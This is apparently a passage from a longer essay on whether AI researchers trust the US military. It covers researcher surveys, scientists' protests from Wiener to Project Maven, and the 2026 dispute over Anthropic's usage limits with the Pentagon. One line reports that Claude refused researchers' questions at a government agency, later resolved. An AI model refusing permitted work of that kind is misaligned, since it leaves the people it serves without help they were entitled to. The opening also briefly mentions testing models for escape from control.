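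Shanahan and Reiner address part of their foreword to the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They note that experts still disagree about whether anyone would see a loss of control coming before it mattered. They conclude that the companies face more uncertainty than "they have publicly admitted", and advise building the capacity inside and outside government to test AI instead of putting everything into the race for more capable systems. A researcher at one of these companies could act on that advice without trusting Shanahan, because she can judge for herself whether her employer's tests would reveal a model escaping control. But Shanahan can no longer commit the Pentagon to anything, so his advice is not evidence that the department would wait for the test results.

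## How far AI researchers distrust the military

Premise 2, that many researchers distrust militaries, is the easiest of the five to test because it only requires asking them. Three research teams did this between 2019 and 2021. One found that people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences had little trust in the military. The other two found that most people in the technology industry did not object to working on Pentagon projects, or were comfortable with many military uses of AI. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the teams asked different people different questions.

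### Trust among conference authors

In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues emailed a survey to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences. They report in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that 524 people, or 17 percent, answered at least some of the questions. About 80 percent of respondents worked in academia.

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that various organisations "were in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI", and how far they would trust each one to do so in the public's best interests. A score of 0 meant no trust at all, 1 not too much, 2 a fair amount and 3 a great deal. Each respondent rated only five organisations, chosen at random. The table compares some of the average scores with those from a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults.

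| Organisation | AI researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.22 |
| US military (researchers working in the US only) | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The American public trusted the military as much as it trusted university researchers, and more than any company. AI researchers ranked the military near the bottom. Pollsters asked the public a slightly different question, about "confidence" in each organisation to develop or manage AI, but that could hardly explain a gap of 0.8 on a three-point scale. The AI researchers trusted the United Nations much more than the public did, so they were not suspicious of every institution.

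Only 56 people working in the United States rated the US military, so the true average for such researchers could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. That whole range is below 1, the score for "not too much" trust.

Researchers gave Facebook an even lower trust score than they gave the military. Yet many researchers at the time built their models with PyTorch, free software from Facebook, because they could inspect the code and see that it worked.

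Zhang and colleagues also asked whether respondents supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on three kinds of project. One was lethal autonomous weapons, which they defined as systems that can target and fire on their own once a human has activated them. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed this work and another 16 percent somewhat opposed it, while 7 percent supported it. Opinion on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies was more divided, with 41 percent against and 28 percent in favour. Only 14 percent opposed work on military logistics, and 44 percent supported it, although they had specified in the question that the software would help store and transport weapons as well as food.

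It should also encourage an official with a safety message that 68 percent of respondents thought AI safety research should have a higher priority than it did. Zhang and colleagues defined such research broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Most of these people would already agree with the colonel from the first section that reliability matters, so she would only need to persuade them that the fault she had found was real and worth their time.

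### Willingness to work on Pentagon projects

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, asked people in the AI industry whether they would work on Pentagon projects. Its report, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), takes its title from two of the answers. CSET held focus groups in late 2019 and, between March and May 2020, emailed the survey to about 4,000 people who listed AI skills on LinkedIn and worked for AI companies in six American metropolitan areas. It received 160 responses, a rate of 4 percent. A later CSET summary, *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, dates the survey to 2019 and gives 164 responses and a rate of 1.4 percent, but the original report describes the fieldwork in much more detail.

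Aiken and colleagues called their respondents "AI professionals", and many of them were engineers or data analysts. Sixty-two percent worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees.

The main question was whether respondents generally felt negative, neutral or positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project. Of the 140 who answered, 38 percent were positive, 39 percent neutral and 24 percent negative, according to CSET. Few felt extremely positive or extremely negative, but more were at the positive extreme.

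Aiken and colleagues also asked for the most convincing reasons for and against such work. Among those who answered in their own words, about 65 percent mentioned doing good, often for their country, as a reason for it, and 59 percent mentioned the fear of doing harm as a reason against. When people chose from a list instead, they most often chose interesting problems as a benefit and discomfort with how the Pentagon would use the work as a drawback.

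Some respondents doubted the Pentagon's ability as well as its intentions. One complained of officials "who don't understand the potential and limits of AI". A respondent with that opinion might ignore a technical warning even from an officer he considered honest, because he would assume she had misunderstood the model.

Respondents' willingness to work on a project depended heavily on its purpose. Aiken and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to read about one of five imaginary contracts and asked whether they would work on it. Eighty-six percent were willing to help predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, and 81 percent for disaster relief around the world. Only 42 percent were willing to work on augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. The groups were small (the 42 percent was eight of 19 people), so the exact figures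 are unreliable. But because assignment was random, the large gap between the disaster relief and battlefield projects probably reflects the projects themselves rather than differences between the groups.

Respondents could also choose from a list of factors that would make them more willing to do Pentagon work. The most popular was a global benefit such as humanitarian relief, followed by a guarantee that the money would pay only for basic research. Just over 40 percent chose a stronger Pentagon commitment to addressing safety and security risks. A growing threat from foreign adversaries would make 40 percent of those who already felt positive more willing, but only 9 percent of those who felt negative. An official who begins a talk on AI safety with the threat from China may therefore do little to persuade the people who most dislike working with the Pentagon.

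People who had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts were more positive than others, especially if they had worked on the contracts themselves, though they may have been positive before doing that work. Aiken and colleagues checked federal contracting records and found that people whose current employers had held Pentagon contracts were no more positive than the rest. Working for a contractor seems to make little difference by itself, perhaps because many employees do not know about the contracts.

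### Comfort with military uses of AI

*Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* reports the largest of the three surveys, run by RAND, a non-profit research institute. RAND surveyed software engineers and other technical staff between December 2020 and April 2021. According to CSET's comparison of the two surveys, RAND received 1,178 responses, a response rate of 1.1 percent, which implies that it invited more than 100,000 people. The sample included engineers at large Silicon Valley companies, graduates of leading computer science departments and employees of defence contractors.

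The Pentagon paid for this survey, with part of the money coming from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which Jack Shanahan had directed. U.S. Department of Defense officials requested permission to run it in *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*. They cited Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and said that a divide with software engineers could limit the department's access to talent. They also complained that commentators had relied on preconceptions or on anecdotes about individual engineers.

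RAND's researchers asked respondents how comfortable they were with various ways the military might use AI. The scenarios differed in whether the system used lethal force, how closely a human supervised it, how far it removed people from the battlefield and how much it could destroy. Seventy-one percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. Many also worried about scenarios where AI recommended lethal force and a human made the decision. But respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with uses such as auditing payments, responding to natural disasters, managing supply chains and intercepting unmanned weapons.

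Respondents do not seem to have objected to force as such, since the last of those uses involves force against machines. Nearly 90 percent thought that military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against aggression, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site. Concern was greater among the engineers the Pentagon most wanted to reach. ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley Over Military Use* reports that at least a third of respondents from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. Less than 2 percent of the Silicon Valley engineers had served in the armed forces, compared with almost 20 percent of those at defence contractors.

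### Why the surveys seem to disagree

CSET's own respondents provide the best evidence that the surveys are compatible. Aiken and colleagues asked 75 of them how much they trusted various organisations to develop AI in the public's best interests, much as Zhang and colleagues had. More than three-quarters trusted their employer and academia at least a fair amount, but only a minority trusted the US military. So this group mostly did not object to Pentagon work, but also mostly did not trust the military to develop AI in the public's interest.

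This is consistent, since people can cooperate with a department they distrust. An engineer may help the Pentagon predict hurricanes and still think it is dangerous for the military to have much say over advanced AI.

Respondents also distinguished between parts of the military. They tended to rate the US Navy favourably, and most had a favourable opinion of DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds speculative research. An official from DARPA would probably get a warmer reception than one speaking for "the US military", though people can view an agency favourably without trusting it.

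Zhang and colleagues' results give only limited support to the idea that the disagreement is between professors, who distrust the military, and engineers in industry, who do not. The 19 respondents in industry gave the US military an average score of 1.00, and the 39 in academia gave it 0.54, but these samples are small. The two groups opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons almost equally, and those in industry were more opposed to surveillance work than those in academia.

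Researchers' views depend more on the type of work. Zhang and colleagues found that 74 percent of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons, close to the 71 percent in RAND's survey who were uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force. On military logistics, 44 percent were in favour, 36 percent neutral and 14 percent opposed, roughly similar to what CSET found for Pentagon projects in general. RAND's sample included people who worked for defence contractors and so should have been friendlier to the military, which makes the agreement about weapons more striking.

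None of the three teams asked whether people would believe an official's warning. Aiken and colleagues came closest, with a question about the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Shanahan had suggested that the dispute over Project Maven might have gone differently if the Pentagon had had such principles when it began. But 67 percent of the respondents who answered were not at all familiar with the Pentagon's principles. After receiving a link to them, over half said the principles made no difference to their willingness to work on Pentagon projects, and nearly all the rest said they were now more willing.

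Few people had heard of the principles, which is unsurprising because they were only weeks or months old. The lack of backlash is more interesting. If distrust made people believe the opposite of whatever the Pentagon said, some respondents should have become less willing, but hardly anyone reacted against the principles. However, only 72 people answered, and the result may not apply to warnings, since the principles were a promise.

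### Strong objections and averages

The US military's average score of 0.73 could mean that nearly everyone distrusted it mildly, or that some people had no trust in it and others had a fair amount. The published average and margin of error would fit, for example, 25 people with no trust at all, 21 with not too much and 10 with a fair amount. In that case, almost half the audience would have had no trust in the military, but nearly a fifth would have been quite ready to listen.

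The share of people willing to do Pentagon work depends even more on which projects are included in the average. Across CSET's five hypothetical contracts, an average of 64 percent of respondents were willing to take part. That figure would have been lower if Aiken and colleagues had described more battlefield projects and fewer storm-related ones, even with no change in anyone's opinion of the Pentagon.

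Average opinion also poorly predicts what a company can do when a minority objects strongly. Google withdrew from Project Maven although fewer than one in 20 of its employees had signed the petition against it. Most of the others may have been neutral, but neutral employees rarely campaign for a contract. Among Zhang and colleagues' respondents, 59 percent supported Google's decision and only 9 percent opposed it, so the objectors had considerable sympathy in the wider field too.

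People may not act on their opinions as firmly as they predict. Of the people Zhang and colleagues asked about lethal autonomous weapons, 31 percent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on them. At Google, thousands of employees signed the letter protesting Project Maven, but few resigned. Maven was not an autonomous weapon, however, so some who stayed might have left over one.

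A minority of researchers who object to military work can block a contract more easily than a safety message. A company may have to abandon a project if its best engineers leave, but a researcher who believes an officer's warning about a fault can start work on it even if a colleague has walked out. The objectors could still discourage her if she feared that her colleagues would think less of her for listening. CSET's results suggest that this fear is uncommon, since few respondents chose negative reactions from peers as a drawback of Pentagon work, although people may not like to admit that they care what their peers think.

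### Missing answers, later years and other countries

The people who answered these surveys may not have been typical. Zhang and colleagues got no reply from 83 percent of the researchers they contacted, CSET from 96 percent of its sample, and RAND from 99 percent. People who despised the Pentagon might have been less likely to answer a survey it had paid for, or more likely, because they wanted to complain. Aiken and colleagues left national defence and security out of some of their invitations, which made no clear difference to how many people replied. This is mildly reassuring, but those who replied may still have had different opinions from those who did not. Aiken and colleagues described their results as a first step.

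The surveys are also old. All three teams finished before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the release of ChatGPT later that year and the disputes of 2026 over military use of AI models. A third of Zhang and colleagues' respondents were doctoral students at the time. The war may have made some researchers, especially in Europe, more sympathetic to armed forces, and the disputes may have made others more suspicious. No one seems to have published a survey of AI researchers' trust in the military from 2025 or 2026. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues questioned national security practitioners in 2026, rather than AI researchers. Claims that researchers distrust the Pentagon today therefore rely on old surveys or on the behaviour of those who protest.

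Even less is known about researchers outside the United States. CSET and RAND surveyed only the American industry. Zhang and colleagues asked people who worked elsewhere, and some who had not named a country, about the military of the country where they did research. Their average trust score was 0.83, so low trust does not seem to be purely American. But only 106 people answered, and the figure combines militaries with very different histories.

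There are hints that trust depends on where people come from. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Europe rated the government of the country where they worked at 1.64 and its military at 0.88, though only 22 rated the government and 24 the military. Those who had studied in China rated the Chinese military at 1.01, while those who had studied in the United States rated it at 0.27. Nearly all the ratings of the Chinese military came from people working in the United States. Only six came from people working in China, which is almost no evidence of how Chinese researchers would receive a warning from their own army.

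## Moral objection to weapons work

Fear of doing harm put many of CSET's respondents off Pentagon work, and this fear concerns benevolence. Some objectors believe that a military's purposes are harmful, at least to the people on the other side. Others accept that its purposes are sometimes good but think that a researcher should not help anyone kill. An official's actions might change the first group's minds, but he can do very little to change the second group's. Researchers have been making both objections since before the term "artificial intelligence" existed.

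### Wiener's refusal

In 1947 a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government during the war. Wiener refused, though he had spent part of the war working on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would fly so that gunners could hit it. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) traces Wiener's science of cybernetics, an ancestor of AI, to that device.

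Scientists customarily gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it. In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) argued that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown this was not always innocent. In his view, the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they were least inclined to trust with it. He thought spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately.

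Wiener's refusal had little practical effect. He admitted that the company could get the paper from the government and called his protest a formality. But he drew other scientists' attention to the letter so they could decide for themselves what to do in a similar position. He also said he did not expect to publish any more work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

Some of Wiener's reasons were predictions that have turned out mostly wrong. Missiles became accurate enough to hit a single building, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though several know how to make one. Someone who objected only to indiscriminate killing might have come to accept some missiles. But Wiener also complained of "the tragic insolence of the military mind", an objection that greater accuracy would not have addressed.

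### The protests at MIT

The Vietnam War led many scientists to object to how their government was using its power. In December 1968, fifty senior members of the MIT faculty, including the heads of biology, chemistry and physics, signed a statement that became the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968). They wrote that the government's actions in Vietnam had "shaken our confidence in its ability to make wise and humane decisions".

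The new group and a mainly student organisation planned a protest for 4 March 1969. According to Bunk, a history website, the professors persuaded the university to endorse a day of reflection on the responsibilities of science, which greatly weakened a planned research strike. Students could attend the talks or strike. Professors who had not joined the group wrote in a *Public Statement* that they all supported its aim of examining the military and social consequences of research.

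That November, 375 demonstrators linked arms and blocked the entrances to MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, a centre of military research. Between 200 and 300 police officers with clubs, tear gas and dogs cleared them within half an hour, and Sternhell (1969) reported 15 minor injuries. The following year MIT announced that it would give up the laboratory, by then named after its founder, Charles Stark Draper. The protesters had changed what their university did, but the laboratory continued its military work as an independent organisation, so the armed forces could still buy what they had before.

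### The pledges against missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. The same year DARPA started a separate programme of AI and computing research, the Strategic Computing Initiative. Its planned applications were an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system to help manage a naval battle group. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) opposed both programmes. The group had begun in 1981 on a mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto.

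*From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes an argument within CPSR over whether to tell people that military computing was wrong or that it would not work. Lucy Suchman, who four decades later co-wrote the critique of Pentagon grants as "enlistment", often led these discussions. The group's first president, Brian Cantwell Smith, favoured technical arguments, and these prevailed in public. In 1984 he, Suchman and Severo Ornstein, who had once worked on an American air-defence system, warned that AI might act inappropriately in unanticipated situations and concluded that nobody should rely on it for decisions that could be devastating. This safety message to the military came from researchers who also had moral objections to nuclear weapons.

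David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, said that he had no moral objection to weapons in general. In June 1985 he resigned from a Pentagon panel on computing for missile defence. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) gives his reasons, which were almost entirely technical.

An engineer who tests a bridge under several loads can be fairly sure how it will behave under the loads in between, because a small change in load causes only a small change in the bridge. Testing doesn't give the same assurance for software, because a large program can be in an enormous number of states and a trivial change may make it fail. Programmers make software reliable by trying it in realistic conditions and repairing it in use. Parnas recalled debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

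A missile shield would have to work the first time. Its programmers would not know in advance what the enemy's missiles and decoys looked like, or which of their own sensors would survive. The first realistic test would be a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could repair the program. Parnas did not expect AI to help. AI programs at the time followed rules of thumb copied from human experts, and he trusted them even less than badly organised ordinary programs because nobody could tell when they would fail.

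The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* reported that some other experts said Parnas had been too hasty, since the panel existed to find problems and try to solve them. The Eastport Study Group, whose members came from industry, government and universities, took a more favourable view of the software in *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986).

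Two years after he resigned, Parnas had a moral objection as well. In an interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he said that he wanted no more contracts with the US military because it was not "a force for security in the world". The military had not punished him for speaking out, and he was surprised to have kept his contracts. He was troubled that scientists who privately admitted that Reagan's shield was not real told him the programme was good for their laboratories. His doubts about the software grew into doubts about the institution, partly because people in it would not say in public what they believed.

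Thousands of other scientists signed a pledge, which the American Physical Society has reproduced, neither to seek nor to accept the programme's money. They argued that taking part would lend their universities' names to a dubious programme while its backers were trying to win over Congress. Kogut, one of the organisers, put the number of signers at nearly 7,000 in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. He objected mainly because he thought the shield would make nuclear war more likely. Thompson, Lawler and colleagues (1985) made a similar refusal in *Statement on Star Wars* on behalf of eight people in computer science at Berkeley.

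The boycott did not leave the Pentagon short of researchers. Its missile-defence office received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only a tenth of them, a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (*Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*). The office's chief scientist said most of those who signed the pledge worked in fields irrelevant to the programme. He had a motive to play down the pledge, but one of its organisers also conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work.

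Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that nobody built the space-based shield. The pledge may have encouraged scepticism in Congress, but the technical difficulties and the end of the Cold War seem more likely causes. The end of the Cold War also weakened CPSR. Its membership fell from a peak of 3,100 in the late 1980s to 1,800 in 1995, and it turned to online privacy and free speech, with money from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Many members had joined because they feared nuclear war, and they lost interest as the danger receded.

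### Autonomous weapons and the KAIST boycott

In the 2010s the objectors turned to autonomous weapons. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They expected such weapons to become cheap and easy to copy, and so to reach terrorists and dictators. They also feared a public backlash against AI. They did not ask for a ban on all military AI, and they acknowledged that AI could make battlefields safer for people, especially civilians.

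The letter called on governments to act, while a pledge in July 2018 committed its signers not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 2,000 people signed it, along with companies and other organisations. Google DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, were among them. The pledge had no enforcement mechanism, and a signer could keep it while working on almost any other military system.

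A dispute earlier that year had shown what a boycott with a narrow demand could achieve. KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, had opened a centre for defence AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Times Higher Education reported that, according to Korean media, the centre's projects included armed quadcopters and unmanned submarines equipped with AI. The researchers who objected also worried about Hanwha itself, which made cluster munitions and a robotic sentry gun, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018).

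In April 2018, 56 AI and robotics researchers said they would not work with any part of KAIST until its president assured them the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales organised the boycott, and Fortune (2018) named Geoffrey Hinton as another signer. KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave the assurance. The researchers called his commitment "swift and clear" and said they would visit and collaborate again, according to the South China Morning Post's *Boycott ends after South Korean university pledges to not build ‘killer robots’*.

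KAIST did not appear to give up its partnership with Hanwha, as HotHardware's *South Korean University Denies Development Of Killer Robots After Facing Boycott* reported, and it could still do other defence research. The researchers accepted Shin's public word and do not seem to have asked for inspections, perhaps because he ran a university that needed foreign colleagues and had much to lose if he broke his word. They might not have accepted the same assurance from a general.

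### Project Maven and Google's principles

The Pentagon's Project Maven used AI to pick out objects in drone video. Google employees who learned of the company's role wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They also said the project would damage Google's reputation, as CBS News' *Google Employees Demand Company Stop Work On U.S. Military Project* reported.

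Google replied that the software flagged images for a person to review and was for "non-offensive uses only", according to Fortune (2018). The employees thought it could make drone strikes more accurate, according to IT-Online (2018). Greater accuracy does not reassure someone who wants no part in the strikes, and it may help the military carry out more of them. A military official might still expect it to reassure people, because a more accurate strike should kill fewer bystanders.

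A Google spokesman said most of the signatures came before the company had been able to explain the project, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. The explanation does not seem to have stopped the protest, because the number of signers rose from just over 3,000 in early April to the more than 4,000 that Digital Trends reported in June. Academics wrote to the company's leaders in ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*. Estimates of how many employees resigned range from "about a dozen", which Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter* takes from the news site Gizmodo, to the "dozens" reported by Kelleher (2018) in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

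Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June 2018 Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google promised not to develop weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and any technology whose purpose violated widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, although the employees had wanted it out of the business of war entirely.

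Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after making them. When the news agency AFP asked why, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post by Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president (Fortune, 2025). The post, Google's *Responsible AI*, does not mention the deleted promises. Hassabis and Manyika wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and international bodies had since published common standards for it, and that countries were competing to lead in it. They believed that "democracies should lead in AI development", and that companies and governments with the same values should create AI that protects people and supports national security.

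Google also wrote that it would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. Google (2026) reported that the revised principles still guided its work. An employee who objected to a weapons contract could no longer say that the company had ruled out such work. She would have to show that the risks were too great, and executives who wanted the contract could weigh them differently.

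The reasons in the post support dropping the promise about weapons better than the one about surveillance. If democracies need good weapons, a company that wants to defend democracies has a reason to help make them. It is harder to see why democracies need surveillance that violates international norms, the only kind Google had promised not to support.

Google made and withdrew these promises, so the episode is not direct evidence about whether the Pentagon keeps its promises. But an employee who had relied on Google's principles to keep her work out of weapons lost that protection, and might trust the next set of principles less. By 2026, staff at several AI companies were again protesting about military contracts.

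### The case for military work

Hassabis and Manyika's appeal to democracy has a long history among scientists. Albert Einstein, a pacifist for much of his life, came to believe that refusing to work on weapons could sometimes leave the world to its worst enemies. Parnas cited Einstein in the 1987 interview in which he turned down further American contracts. Parnas would not build nuclear weapons for anyone, but he admired countries such as Switzerland, whose forces threatened only invaders, and he would consider work that made Canada safer. He also thought it might be good to develop a precise weapon that could stop an armed force without hurting anyone else.

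If Parnas was right, the morality of weapons work depends on who will control the weapon and what they will do with it. Researchers who agree on this can still disagree about the United States, depending on whether they think of the countries it defends or the countries it has bombed.

A defender of weapons work can also appeal to deterrence. If a state can retaliate, its enemies may not attack, so a weapon could save lives without being fired. Wiener's prediction that knowledge of a weapon would lead to its use leaves out this possibility. Supporters of deterrence credit it with the absence of nuclear war since 1945, while sceptics credit luck, and we cannot tell who is right from a single run of history. But someone who accepts deterrence may still refuse to build a weapon that could undermine it. For example, a country with a working missile shield might think it could attack without suffering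 retaliation, and a rival who feared this might build more missiles or fire first.

Other researchers accept that a military will build a system with or without them, and conclude that it should be built well. CNAS made a similar argument after Google left Maven. Parnas's early career offers some support for this view. In 1971 the US Navy asked him to review a new computer, and he found the design inept. He would not have seen the design if he had refused all military work. He and scientists from the Naval Research Laboratory spent several years persuading senior officers that the project was a waste of money, and they eventually defeated it.

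The figures from 1986 also support this argument. If ten groups apply for every grant, a refusal mainly changes who does the research. The system will be worse if the people who refuse are more careful than their replacements, though nobody seems to have measured whether they are. But a respected scientist who joins a bad programme makes it look better. Parnas probably did more to expose the flaws in missile defence by leaving the panel than he could have by staying, but his resignation attracted attention because he had been a trusted insider.

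Even some critics of missile defence disliked the boycott. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, was deeply concerned about the programme's goals but urged "extreme caution" in restraining university research or pressuring colleagues. He defended researchers' freedom to decide for themselves, which Wiener had also wanted.

Many researchers decided to take military money. Finn and DuPont note that military funding dominated American computer science and electrical engineering during this period, and that about half of Silicon Valley's chips once went to the armed forces. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about a billion dollars between 1983 and 1993. Its managers had included the military applications to satisfy generals and justify the programme to Congress, and many computer scientists supported it because it would pay for a generation of research. Charles's *Low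 Profile for SDI Work on Campus* reports that the engineer J. R. Shealy used missile-defence money to grow semiconductor crystals at Cornell.

So the relationship was never simply hostile, and several of the best-known objectors had worked for the military themselves. Wiener had designed a gun predictor, Ornstein had worked on air defence and Parnas had written software for a fighter jet. These three cases give officials reason to doubt that critics would change their minds if they knew the armed forces better.

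### Which objections better conduct could answer

Nothing an official does will satisfy a researcher who thinks it wrong to help anyone kill. She can be convinced that he is honest, that his weapons are accurate and that he obeys the law, and still refuse to help. *Software Ethics Casebook* calls the Google employees' letter pacifist, and its central demand was absolute, though some of the 4,000 signers may have objected only to drone strikes. Strict pacifists are probably a minority among AI researchers, since few of Zhang and colleagues' respondents opposed work on military logistics.

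At the other extreme, the researchers who boycotted KAIST objected to one kind of weapon and said what would satisfy them. The university could meet their demand without giving up defence research. A defence ministry could try the same with objectors whose demands are equally specific, if the objectors were willing to believe the ministry.

The MIT professors' objection lies in between. They had lost confidence in the government because of the Vietnam War, and could presumably have regained it if the government had behaved differently for long enough. But an officer in charge of AI safety cannot end a war or promise that the next one will be just. Someone who distrusts a military because of what presidents order it to do needs to see better conduct from presidents, whom the officer cannot control.

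Parnas would have had to reconsider his first objection if the Pentagon had found a way to test a missile shield realistically. By 1987 a successful test would no longer have been enough, because he expected the US military to misuse even a perfectly reasonable weapon.

A pacifist researcher may believe a military official's safety message and still decline to act on it, because the fix could also improve weapons. Suppose a colonel reports that vision software confuses vehicles in dusty conditions. Fixing this would make self-driving cars safer, but it might also help a drone find its target. The researcher has much less reason to hesitate if the colonel warns her that thieves could steal her laboratory's models, or that an automated warning system might mistake a flock of birds for an attack.

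## Distrust over who controls how a model is used

A researcher who would gladly help an army clear mines may still object to giving it a model it can use for anything, because she is unsure of the army's integrity. An official may assure her that the army will not use the model to spy on citizens, but she has to judge whether it will keep that promise in five years, under other commanders, when she cannot check.

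She cannot check because armed forces do their secret work on classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet. An ordinary customer's questions to a chatbot go to the developer's servers, where the company can look for misuse and cut the customer off. On a classified network, the developer may see nothing. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, guesses that Google's models run on servers inside the military's own data centres. Turner also notes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that even Anthropic's chief executive does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of an Iranian girls' school.

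A developer that cannot monitor how its model is used has to rely largely on its contract. "Any lawful use" terms let a government use a model for any legal purpose and give the developer no veto. In 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept such terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon stopped working with it. Several Google researchers resigned after their company accepted.

### Anthropic's two limits

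The Pentagon had used Claude in military operations since 2024. In January 2026 it asked Anthropic for "unrestricted use" of its models for "all lawful purposes", according to the radio station WFMD. Turner reports that a memo that month gave all Pentagon AI contractors 180 days to agree to similar terms. Anthropic was willing to keep supplying Claude but wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

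Anthropic's stated reason was partly technical. According to the judge's introduction to the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the company said that Claude was not ready for safe use in either role. This safety message went in the opposite direction from the colonel's. A developer was warning a military about the developer's own product, and the administration treated the warning as insubordination.

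In late February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th to drop the limits or be designated a supply-chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude its products on national security grounds. Anthropic indicated on Thursday that it would keep them. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he made formal on 3 March. He and Trump also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Turner writes that Hegseth later backed down from the widest version of the ban, but thinks the announcement had already frightened Anthropic's customers.

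OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the same Friday. It claimed to have secured the limits that Anthropic had wanted, though Turner reports that some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures and then, on 27 August, ruled for the company. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. She found that the designation did not fit that law and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

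The federal appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. In April it had refused to suspend the designation, and at a hearing in May two of the three judges worried that Claude was unpredictable. One of them, Neomi Rao, called it "a fundamental black box". The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The law in this case covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system, and the majority held that a supplier could pose such a risk without meaning any harm.

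According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that an operation the Pentagon was considering would break its terms of use. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the model after delivery. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

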